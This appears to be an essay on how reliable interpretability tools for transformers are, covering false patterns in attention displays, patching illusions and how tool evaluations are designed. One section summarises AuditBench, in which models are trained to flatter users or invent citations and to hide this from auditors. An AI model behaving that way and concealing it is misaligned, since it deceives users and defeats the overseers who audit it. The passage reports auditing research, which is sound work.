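Some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning. For each neuron, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by the neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, it happened in all four datasets, compared with almost none expected by chance. Many of the words were common, such as "can", "is" and "she". Reading a neuron's top ten sentences is a poor way to discover such a direction, because each sentence contains several ideas and the most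 striking one may be unrelated to the direction.

The study examined the final layer of one model and looked only informally at two earlier layers. It didn't examine attention heads. But researchers still name learned features by reading the texts that activate them most, so there is still a risk that the patterns they see won't hold elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing any interpretation on several datasets.

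### How browsing produces false patterns

Even within one dataset, a person who looks at enough heads will find patterns that are not there. Suppose a user examines 36 attention heads, the number in the BERTSum search, on five examples each. Suppose also that a given pattern appears by chance in one example out of five. The probability that it appears in all five examples for a given head is $0.2^5$, or 0.00032, and the expected number of false finds among the 36 heads is

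$$36\times0.2^5\approx0.01$$

This is reassuring, but it applies only to a user looking for one particular pattern. Someone who browses freely might accept any of 100 patterns, such as attention to names, verbs, commas or the start of a clause. The expected number of false finds then rises to about 1.2. If the user also accepts patterns that fit only four of the five examples, the number rises to about 24. Such leniency is realistic, since the patterns that annotators found among BERT's top ten sentences fitted about seven of them on average.

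Raising 0.2 to the fifth power assumes that the examples are independent, but examples from the same corpus are not. A pattern that occurs in 20% of all English texts might occur in 60% of news articles, perhaps because they contain many names and quotations. The chance of seeing it in all five news articles is then $0.6^5$, or 0.078, so a user looking only for this pattern should expect to find it in about three of the 36 heads. Checking more news articles would not fully correct the mistake, because the pattern really is common in news. The user would have to check other kinds of text to see how limited it is.

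Statisticians call the general problem multiple comparisons. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, the analyst will find about 13 correlations, about 5 of them false.

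They argue that looking at a chart often counts as a test, even if the user never runs a statistical test. For example, a user might compare the salaries of men and women, see nothing interesting, and go on to compare married men and women. The first chart influenced what the user looked at next, so it was part of the search. Similarly, someone who clicks through thirty attention heads and reports one has searched all thirty, but a published case study usually describes only that one.

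### Analysts exploring data with known answers

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people make such mistakes. They asked 28 moderately experienced analysts to explore artificial datasets of 300 or 1,000 records about either the customers of a shopping website or people's sleep. The analysts used an interactive tool to draw and filter charts, and wrote down the observations they considered reliable. Because the researchers had generated the data, they could mark each observation as true or false, and they found that over 60% were false.

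This percentage depends on how many real relationships the researchers put into the data, so it can't serve as an estimate for attention displays. But it does show that sensible people with a good tool can be wrong more often than right, even when asked to report only what they consider reliable.

The experiment also compared three ways of confirming an observation. Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, his doctoral thesis, illustrates them with a charity that sends its donors a different gift each year. An employee looks at ten years of data and notices that unusually many new donors gave again after receiving a USB drive. In fact, the data are random. The three methods produce different p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect:

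- Testing the idea on the same data gives a p-value of 0.028, below the usual limit of 0.05, so the false finding appears to be confirmed.
- Testing it on new data gives a result that is not significant.
- Testing it on the same data, with a correction for all ten years the employee looked at, gives a p-value of 0.306, which is also not significant.

The same was true of the analysts' observations. Testing them on the data that had suggested them left many false findings, while testing them on a separate dataset left far fewer. Correcting for every comparison an analyst had made worked about as well as using new data, but the researchers had to use interviews and eye tracking to work out what those comparisons were.

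Few users of an attention display could keep such a record, but they rarely need to. A charity has to wait a year for new data, whereas a researcher with a language model can usually run it on another thousand texts the same afternoon. Checking a pattern against new data, the most reliable of the three methods, is therefore also the most practical for studying transformers.

### Is looking the same as testing?

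Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, object to treating each visual comparison as one hypothesis test. They describe looking at a graph as a model check, in which viewers compare what the graph shows of the real data with what they imagine it would show if some model were true. For example, a dark cell that links "victim" to an earlier "victim" would surprise only someone who expected the weight to go elsewhere.

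A single graph allows many such comparisons at once, and viewers may not know what they expected until something looks wrong, so no one can say how many tests this amounts to. If Hullman and Gelman are right, a researcher could never count the acceptable patterns, which the calculation above set at 100. They also point out that the usual hypothesis of no effect is often implausible. Some heads are bound to link repeated words a little more than chance would predict, and the useful questions are by how much and on which texts.

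They cite the experiment on false insights as evidence that analysts draw conclusions the data don't support, and they want tools to help users compare a graph with explicit expectations. One technique they discuss is the lineup, which hides the real graph among graphs of simulated data. If nothing distinguishes the real graph from 19 simulated ones, a viewer has a 5% chance of picking it out.

A tool could do this with attention maps, but the choice of decoys would matter. If the tool made them by shuffling the weights in each row, any head that mostly attends to neighbouring words would stand out as a diagonal line. Decoys that kept the typical distance between tokens would better test whether a head follows grammar, for the same reason that Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with fixed-position rules.

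Both sides of this argument accept that a pattern found by exploring is provisional. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) cites John Tukey, a statistician who promoted exploratory analysis, as calling it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. Testing on new texts also avoids the need to count comparisons. If a researcher states one pattern and tests it on texts that nobody has looked at, its chance of passing by luck does not depend on how many other patterns the researcher considered beforehand.

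### Stating a belief before looking

If people see patterns too easily, asking what they expect before they see the data might help. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, tested this with 80 people recruited online. Each answered 16 questions about the relationship between two quantities, such as the number of celebrities in a film and its rating. Half first drew the trend line they expected. Everyone then saw a scatterplot and described what they thought the true relationship was. Most plots had only nine points, and six of the 16 showed samples that did not reflect the true relationship.

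| | Correct answers | Share of reported relationships that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Drew their expectation first | 54.0% | 47.2% |
| Saw the data straight away | 44.5% | 53.5% |

Drawing the line helped, but nearly half of the relationships these participants reported were still false. Koonchanok and colleagues had expected it to help most with misleading samples, but found no evidence that it did.

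The design also favoured participants who ignored the data and trusted their expectations. The researchers had asked 40 other people what they believed about each question and set the true answers to match the average beliefs, so common sense would often have been right. People studying transformers cannot count on this. Someone who has read about heads that link pronouns to names will expect to find one, but the model they are studying may not have one.

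The experiment showed signs of this risk. Participants who had drawn a line were less willing to trust the larger samples of 40 points, and one wrote that "the sample is wrong in some sense". A second experiment, with 120 people, tried to counteract this by highlighting the points that contradicted a participant's line or showing how uncertain the sample was. Neither made a reliable difference.

*Odds and insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) found that displays of uncertainty can reduce false discoveries in a different task, where people made many comparisons and were paid for good decisions. How much these displays help may therefore depend on the task, or on whether people have a reason to be cautious.

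Writing down an expected pattern before counting how often it occurs prevents a researcher exploring a transformer from later changing the pattern to fit the counts. This is probably a greater benefit than any clearer thinking that comes from writing it down.

### When an intervention creates its own effect

Changing a model is usually a better test than looking at it, but interventions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) examined activation patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In this method, researchers copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, they save one component's activations as the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then substitute them for that component's activations as it processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

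Some researchers copy only the part of the activation that lies along one direction $\mathbf{v}$, to find out exactly where the information is:

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}}=\text{act}_B+(p_A-p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the values of the two activations along the direction $\mathbf{v}$. Makelov and colleagues show that this can change the answer even if the model does not normally use that direction.

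Suppose a component's activation has two numbers. The first is 2 for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −2 for one about the Colosseum, but it has no effect on the rest of the model. The second could change the answer if it were large, but it is 0 for both prompts. A researcher patches along the direction halfway between the two axes, which is (0.71, 0.71). The Eiffel Tower's value along this direction is 1.41 and the Colosseum's is −1.41. To replace the Colosseum's value with the Eiffel Tower's, the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (2, 2), to the Colosseum's activation of (−2, 0). The result is (0, 2), so the second number now has a value that neither prompt produces, and the model outputs "Paris".

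The patch has switched on an inactive part of the model, but the researcher would wrongly conclude that this direction stores the landmark's location. Copying the whole activation would have given (2, 0) and left the answer unchanged. Experiments that replace all of a head's attention weights, like the one on gender bias, are therefore less prone to this problem.

The illusion can easily arise in feed-forward networks. In GPT-2 Small, each of these networks reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where a model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. They searched for directions with a strong effect on the output and found one in a feed-forward layer that seemed to store the position of the names. But earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost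 nothing to the task.

The researchers also found a direction for the same information in the hidden states that connect the layers, and this direction passed further tests. They checked its role in the steps between the patch and the answer, as well as its effect on the answer. They argue that patching is less likely to mislead in these hidden states. They don't reject the method, but they conclude that a successful patch needs support from other evidence.

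The main dispute is about what counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out, but they think it unlikely that so many layers would work this way. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, replied in 2024 that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the practical examples to how that team had trained and evaluated the search.

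The reply makes the label "illusion" less certain, but the arithmetic still shows that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. A simple check is to remove the part of the direction that the rest of the model ignores and patch along what remains. In the example above, the patch would then do nothing, because the second number is 0 for both prompts. Since the label is disputed, a researcher should treat such a failure as a reason for more experiments, not proof of an illusion. Testing more landmarks would not reveal the problem, because the ignored number would differ between those prompts too.

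### Practical safeguards

Researchers can guard against most of these errors without giving up exploration. Before opening the tool, they can set aside some texts that nobody will look at. When they notice a pattern, they should write it down precisely enough for a program to count it, and state what result would count as failure. For example, "This head matches related words" is too vague, but a program can check that "when a word occurs twice, the later occurrence puts at least 30% of its weight on the earlier one."

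The program then counts how often the pattern occurs in the texts set aside, as Li and colleagues did on a larger scale when they measured global relevance. With only 100 new, independent examples, a pattern that occurs in 20% of texts has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in at least half of them. That chance is so small that it hardly matters whether the user considered one pattern or thousands.

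These texts usually come from the same corpus as the displayed ones, so they can't show whether the pattern holds for other kinds of writing. That requires a second corpus, preferably one that differs in subject, style and length. Pairing news with fiction would be a stronger test than pairing two collections of newspaper articles. A developer who only wants to improve a news summariser can reasonably skip this step, as long as they limit their claim to news.

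A researcher should also run the same count on a model with random weights, because some patterns come from the architecture or the text rather than from training. For example, a decoder's mask gives the first token of a ten-token text 29% of all attention even if every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, compared with 10% in an encoder. A user who saw this on a display might think the model had learned to attend to the first word.

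Researchers who train classifiers on a model's activations can use a similar control. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) describes one for classifiers that predict parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. A researcher trains one classifier on the real labels and another on randomly assigned labels, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. If the accuracies are 95% and 90%, the difference is only five points, and most of the first classifier's accuracy may come from its ability to memorise labels.

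## Whether the tool made the difference

Suppose a researcher notices a pattern on a display, confirms it on new texts, and shows by changing the model that the pattern matters. The finding is sound, but the display may have contributed little. The researcher might have found the same thing by reading the model's output, writing a short script or searching earlier papers. Tool builders claim that their tools help people make discoveries, so they also need evidence about what people discover without them.

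### From a finding to a useful tool

A typical case study invites this inference:

1. A researcher used the tool and found something.
2. The finding is true and worth having.
3. The tool is therefore useful.

The conclusion also assumes that without the tool, the researcher would have missed the finding or taken much longer to reach it. Some case studies look weaker when checked against this premise. The user of the 2023 interface noticed that PEGASUS expanded people's names, but anyone who read the summaries next to the articles could have seen that, and a spreadsheet could have sorted the summaries by their consistency score. The rhyme study supports the premise better, because the finished couplet doesn't show when Haiku chose "rabbit", and reading more couplets would not have answered that question.

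Even if a tool made the difference for one researcher, it may not help most people. For example, eight of 20 researchers might find the cause of an error with a tool, while seven of another 20 find it without the tool. The tool's builders could then publish eight true success stories, even though the tool made the difference for only about one researcher.

A visualisation tool combines a method of calculation, a picture of the results, and the ability to click through them, and any of these might be responsible for a finding. Xiao and colleagues, for example, found attention sinks with static plots, so their discovery is evidence that looking at attention weights is useful, but not that interactive software is.

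### What each kind of evaluation can show

In a usage scenario, the tool's developers describe how they or an imagined user would work with it. This shows that the tool can display a certain fact and that a user could find it by sensible steps. The developers know the tool better than anyone and often know the answer in advance, so a scenario gives little evidence of how a newcomer would do.

An expert case study follows a real specialist, ideally someone who did not build the tool and is working on their own problem. It can show that the specialist reached a conclusion and considered the tool helpful, but it rarely shows whether they would have reached the same conclusion with their usual methods.

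In a user study, researchers recruit people and give them tasks. If the tasks have known answers, researchers can measure how often people succeed and how long they take. Many user studies only ask for opinions, which can show that an interface is confusing but don't measure what people achieved with it.

Only a controlled comparison, in which researchers randomly assign people to the tool or to an alternative and compare the results, directly estimates the difference a tool makes. The choice of alternative matters because people using a display of attention weights could do better than people with no tool and still do worse than people using a twenty-line script.

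### What 52 visualisation papers measured

Subramonyam and Hullman examined how researchers evaluate visual tools for machine learning. From 414 papers published between 2010 and 2022, they selected the 76 that offered an interactive tool, explained how a person could use it to change a model or its data, and included some evaluation. They read 52 of these closely.

| What the paper reported | Papers out of 52 |
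|---|---|
| An evaluation in the style of a case study | 52 |
| An action that someone actually took after using the tool | 27 |
| An action that an expert took | 15 |
| Only a hypothetical action | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its development | 19 |
| A measurement of users' performance | 8 |

Even the 19 papers that reported an effect mostly compared a model before and after a change. In one, an expert added batch normalisation, a standard technique for stabilising training, and the model's error fell by 9%. The change helped, but an experienced engineer might have tried it without the tool. Measuring users' performance doesn't guarantee a comparison of work with and without the tool either. One of the eight papers that measured it tracked how label accuracy improved over successive rounds of an algorithm.

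Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers usually presented one to three successes, and that some had the same experts help design a tool and then evaluate it. Authors seldom reported how long they searched for a good example, so readers can't tell whether a success took ten minutes or three months. The paper on LSTMVis, a tool for recurrent networks, was an exception, since its authors said they had explored many possible analyses before choosing which to present.

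The survey is only indirect evidence about transformer tools. Twenty of the 52 systems were for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and eight were for recurrent networks. BertViz and T3-Vis are not in the sample.

Tool builders can reply that they are doing design studies. In a design study, researchers work with specialists on a real problem, build something that might help, and report what they learned about designing such tools. One convincing success is then a reasonable result, because it shows that the approach can work, and running a large trial on every prototype would waste money. Subramonyam and Hullman largely accept this and say that it may be too early to expect such results to replicate. They object, which seems fair, when authors go on to claim that a tool improves models or shows the value of human knowledge in general.

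### Two more attention displays

*Dodrio* (2021) describes a tool that draws each attention head as a circle. The circle's colour shows whether the head follows grammar or attends to words that matter for meaning, such as those with strong sentiment. By default, a larger circle means the head's highest attention weight is larger on average.

The paper contains three short case studies. In the first, BERT had to connect "it" in a film review with "film" rather than "genre", and a head in the first layer linked the two words. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the model expects a writer's sentiment to stay consistent. But a head that links pronouns to the subject of the sentence would look the same, and the paper doesn't test a sentence in which the two explanations differ. The second study found a head that attends to certain grammatical relations, which confirmed earlier work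 by Clark and colleagues.

The third case study compared BERT with DistilBERT. Every head in DistilBERT had an average highest weight close to 1, and heads in the later layers scored low for both grammar and meaning. *Dodrio* suggests that these heads may have learned some other linguistic knowledge. A more mundane explanation is that they are inactive, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on a separator token would also have a highest weight near 1 and low scores for grammar and meaning. Measuring how much attention goes to separators would be an easy way to check. *Dodrio* does not test its hypothesis and mentions a user study only as a plan.

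Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues (2021) present AttViz in *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces*. The tool shows the attention weight from each token to itself. They trained BERT to sort BBC news articles into five topics, with 96% accuracy, and looked at a few short segments. In a segment classified as politics, one head highlighted "development". In a segment classified as business, "trillion" and "uk" had high values.

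Unusually, AttViz can average these weights over a whole dataset. Škrlj and colleagues did this for the news articles and for two collections of insults and hate speech. The tokens with the highest averages were not necessarily keywords, and swear words did not dominate in the other two collections. The sensible-looking words in the news segments may therefore be unrepresentative. The builders noticed this themselves, which is a good argument for showing dataset averages next to individual examples.

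### The transformer case studies compared

The table includes the main case studies of tools for transformers, and the rhyme study for comparison. It also includes two usage scenarios from *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for exploring learned features.

| Case study | Who ran it | Examples reported | Check on a wider dataset | New finding? | Measured consequence |
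|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz, gender in GPT-2 | The tool's author | One pair of prompts | Only in a later study | Bias known, head new | Later study: the head affects predictions |
| T3-Vis, Yahoo Answers | Builders' group | A few texts | No | Errors specific to one model | None |
| T3-Vis, patterns in BERTSum | Builders' group | Five per task | Yes | Patterns known, importance in a summariser new | Better summaries from a small model |
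| 2023 interface, invented names | Unidentified user | One pair of names | None reported | Possibly | None |
| 2023 interface, translation | Unidentified user | Number not reported | No | Mostly known | None |
| 2023 interface, question answering | Unidentified user | One question | No | Untested hypothesis | None |
| *Dodrio* | Authors | One sentence in detail | Head scores only | Mostly known, one untested hypothesis | None |
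| AttViz | Authors | A few news segments | Averages for three datasets | Minor observations | None |
| ConceptViz, plants and superheroes | Two experts | Two concepts | Sampled texts for each feature | Details about individual features | Changed text for one prompt per concept |
| InTraVisTo, reversed number | Builders | One number | No | Untested explanation | Changed answer, still wrong |
| Attribution graphs, rhyme | Method's developers | One couplet in detail | 25 poems | Yes | Inserted word ended the line in 70% of poems |

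None of these studies compared people who used the tool with people who lacked it. Most of the people who ran the studies had built the tool or worked with its builders, so outsiders might do worse with it.

The patterns in BERTSum and the rhyme study stand out because the researchers changed a model and counted the results, but by then they had stopped relying on the display. A sceptic could reasonably credit the experiments instead of the tool, although the tool may have helped the researchers decide what to test.

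### What twelve students thought of ConceptViz

ConceptViz helps people find features that match a concept such as "plant". The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features at a time. The tool covers the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features per layer. Users type in a concept, look for matching features on a map, and strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's text changes.

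In one usage scenario, an expert opened a feature that had been automatically labelled as referring to plants. A chart compared how strongly the feature responded to each text with how well the text fitted the label. One text stood out for its strong response and poor fit because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The chart usefully drew attention to a flaw in the label, but someone reading the feature's top texts might also have noticed it.

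Li, Wen and colleagues also recruited 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements about the tool on a five-point scale and gave interviews.

The average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for willingness to use the tool again. The students liked it, and their comments would help the builders improve it. One pointed out that users sometimes need several attempts before changing a feature reveals anything.

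The study can't show that ConceptViz makes people better at finding features. The researchers do not report how many students found a suitable feature for negative emotions or how long it took, and they had no comparison group. Neuronpedia would have been an obvious comparison, since ConceptViz gets its feature labels and example texts from there. Half the students could have searched for the same feature on Neuronpedia, and independent judges could have rated the features each group chose.

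### When opinions and results differ

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare randomised comparison. The PatchLens tool lets people without a technical background view a model's hidden states as words and drag a hidden state from one prompt to another. The researchers randomly assigned 61 non-experts to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool, then asked them 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

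| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Participants who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The difference in knowledge is inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. All the user experience measures favoured PatchLens, though only the difference in mental demand was clear. Ratings alone would have made PatchLens look like the better tool, even though its users may have learned less.

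Within each group, people who rated their understanding more highly tended to score better, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But the ratings did not show which tool had taught people more, which is what a tool builder needs to know.

Lincroft and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that shows why a group without any tool is useful. It compared interactive lessons on four subjects with static versions and with no lesson. For language models, scores fell in every group, including the one without a lesson. Without that group, the researchers might have blamed the lessons for the decline.

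These experiments tested beginners, so the results may not apply to researchers. But Lincroft and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning practitioners also trust interpretability tools too much and apply them beyond what the methods support. A trial with experts should therefore count false conclusions as well as correct ones.

### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can make controlled comparisons easier by planting a problem in a model, so that they already know what there is to find. In an auditing game, they train a model to behave in some undesirable way and to conceal it, then ask an investigator to find out what it does. A tool's value is how much better investigators do with it than without it.

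In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess.

The investigator, an AI agent called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and could make ten guesses each time. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

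| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written beginnings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
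| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, as did the logit lens, which translates hidden states into words much as InTraVisTo does. Internal tools did help with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession.

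A tool with a poor average can still be useful for a particular kind of problem. With the conversation summaries, the agent did worse overall but recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with chat alone. It recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 with chat alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced useful evidence in separate tests did not always help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them, and sometimes it could not tell relevant evidence from noise or turn the evidence into a correct guess. Tool builders face the same risk with people, who may look at the wrong part of an accurate display or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

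AuditBench is better designed for measuring usefulness than any of the case studies, but it did not test attention displays or human investigators. A person might see a pattern in a picture that the agent missed in text, and a more capable agent might make better use of the internal tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can depend heavily on how researchers planted a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours also finds those that arise naturally.

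### Influence on NLP research

Inspecting models might still benefit the field by giving researchers ideas, even if individual case studies are weak. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied the influence of interpretability and analysis research on NLP, using a citation graph of 185,384 papers built around two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and a survey of 138 researchers and practitioners.

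Papers on interpretability and analysis were well cited, mostly by papers in other areas of NLP. For 2023, a randomly chosen interpretability paper had a 57% chance of being cited more than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. Citations can be superficial, though. Mosbach and colleagues found many new methods that drew heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential work outside the subfield cited such findings without being driven by them.

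When asked directly, most survey respondents thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not impossible. Of those who worked outside interpretability, 60% said interpretability research had given them ideas. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its impact on progress lower than the others did, perhaps because they also knew the less successful papers.

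This makes it plausible that looking inside models has helped NLP, but it is weak evidence for interactive tools. The study covers work ranging from explanations of single predictions to tests of robustness, and much of it involves no visual display. The respondents chose to take part, and people can't easily judge how a field would have developed without some of its papers. Their answers did vary believably by topic. For example, 72% thought interpretability was very important for work on bias, while 31% thought it was not important for engineering large language models.

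### The case for judging tools by results

Some researchers now want to evaluate interpretability by what people can do with it. *Position: Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the field needs suitable evaluation criteria more than new methods. It proposes judging findings by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Sarti (2026) writes in *From Insights to Impact* that findings about the internals of language models rarely benefit users in practice, and evaluates methods for machine translation through to their use.

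This approach would have exposed several gaps in the case studies. It would have required, for instance, testing the 2023 interface's entropy filter against the simple check for names missing from the article.

Tool builders could object that discoveries are rare and that an average can miss them. If a display leads one user in 50 to an important idea, a trial with 40 users has about a 45% chance of producing no such idea, since $0.98^{40}\approx0.45$. This is a serious objection to using short trials for open-ended research, but it doesn't justify reporting only successes, because builders could record every session and publish the number of hours per useful finding.

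Task results also don't measure everything people want from interpretability. A scientist may want to know how induction heads work without planning to improve a model. For that purpose, it makes more sense to judge an explanation by whether it correctly predicts the effects of new interventions. But developers who claim that their tool helps engineers fix models should have to show that engineers fix more models with it.

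### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test a tool like T3-Vis by training a dozen or more summarisation models, each with a different fault. One model might ignore the second half of every article, another might favour sentences with numbers, and another might replace rare names with common ones. Some models should have natural faults whose causes researchers have already established by intervention, since results from planted faults may not apply to natural ones.

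The participants would be NLP researchers who had no part in building the tool. All of them would have the model, its data and a programming notebook, and the researchers would assign them at random to one of three conditions:

- The first group has nothing else.
- The second group also has ready-made functions that calculate attention weights, importance scores and attributions, and draw fixed plots.
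- The third group has the same calculations in the interactive tool.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether the calculations help, and comparing the last two would show whether interaction adds anything. Each fault should appear equally often in every condition, so that no group has easier problems.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests testing how well people can predict what a model will do on new inputs, identify the cause of an error, or propose a repair, and comparing their results with those of people who had no explanation. In this trial, judges who don't know which group a participant was in would score each diagnosis. The researchers would then carry out the proposed repairs and test the models on new articles. They would also record the time taken and the number of confident but wrong diagnoses.

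The number of participants depends on the size of the difference. Suppose 35% of people find the cause in one condition and 55% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.35\times0.65+0.55\times0.45)}{(0.55-0.35)^2}\approx93$$

people if everyone diagnoses one model. If everyone diagnoses four, and one person's results have a correlation of 0.2, about 37 people per group would be enough, or roughly 110 altogether. That is expensive but feasible for a large laboratory or several universities working together.

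Participants would also need time to learn the tool. An engineer may learn the controls in twenty minutes but might need weeks to recognise which dark cells to ignore. Letting all participants, with or without the tool, practise on other faulty models for a week or two would make the comparison fairer and show whether the tool becomes more useful with experience.
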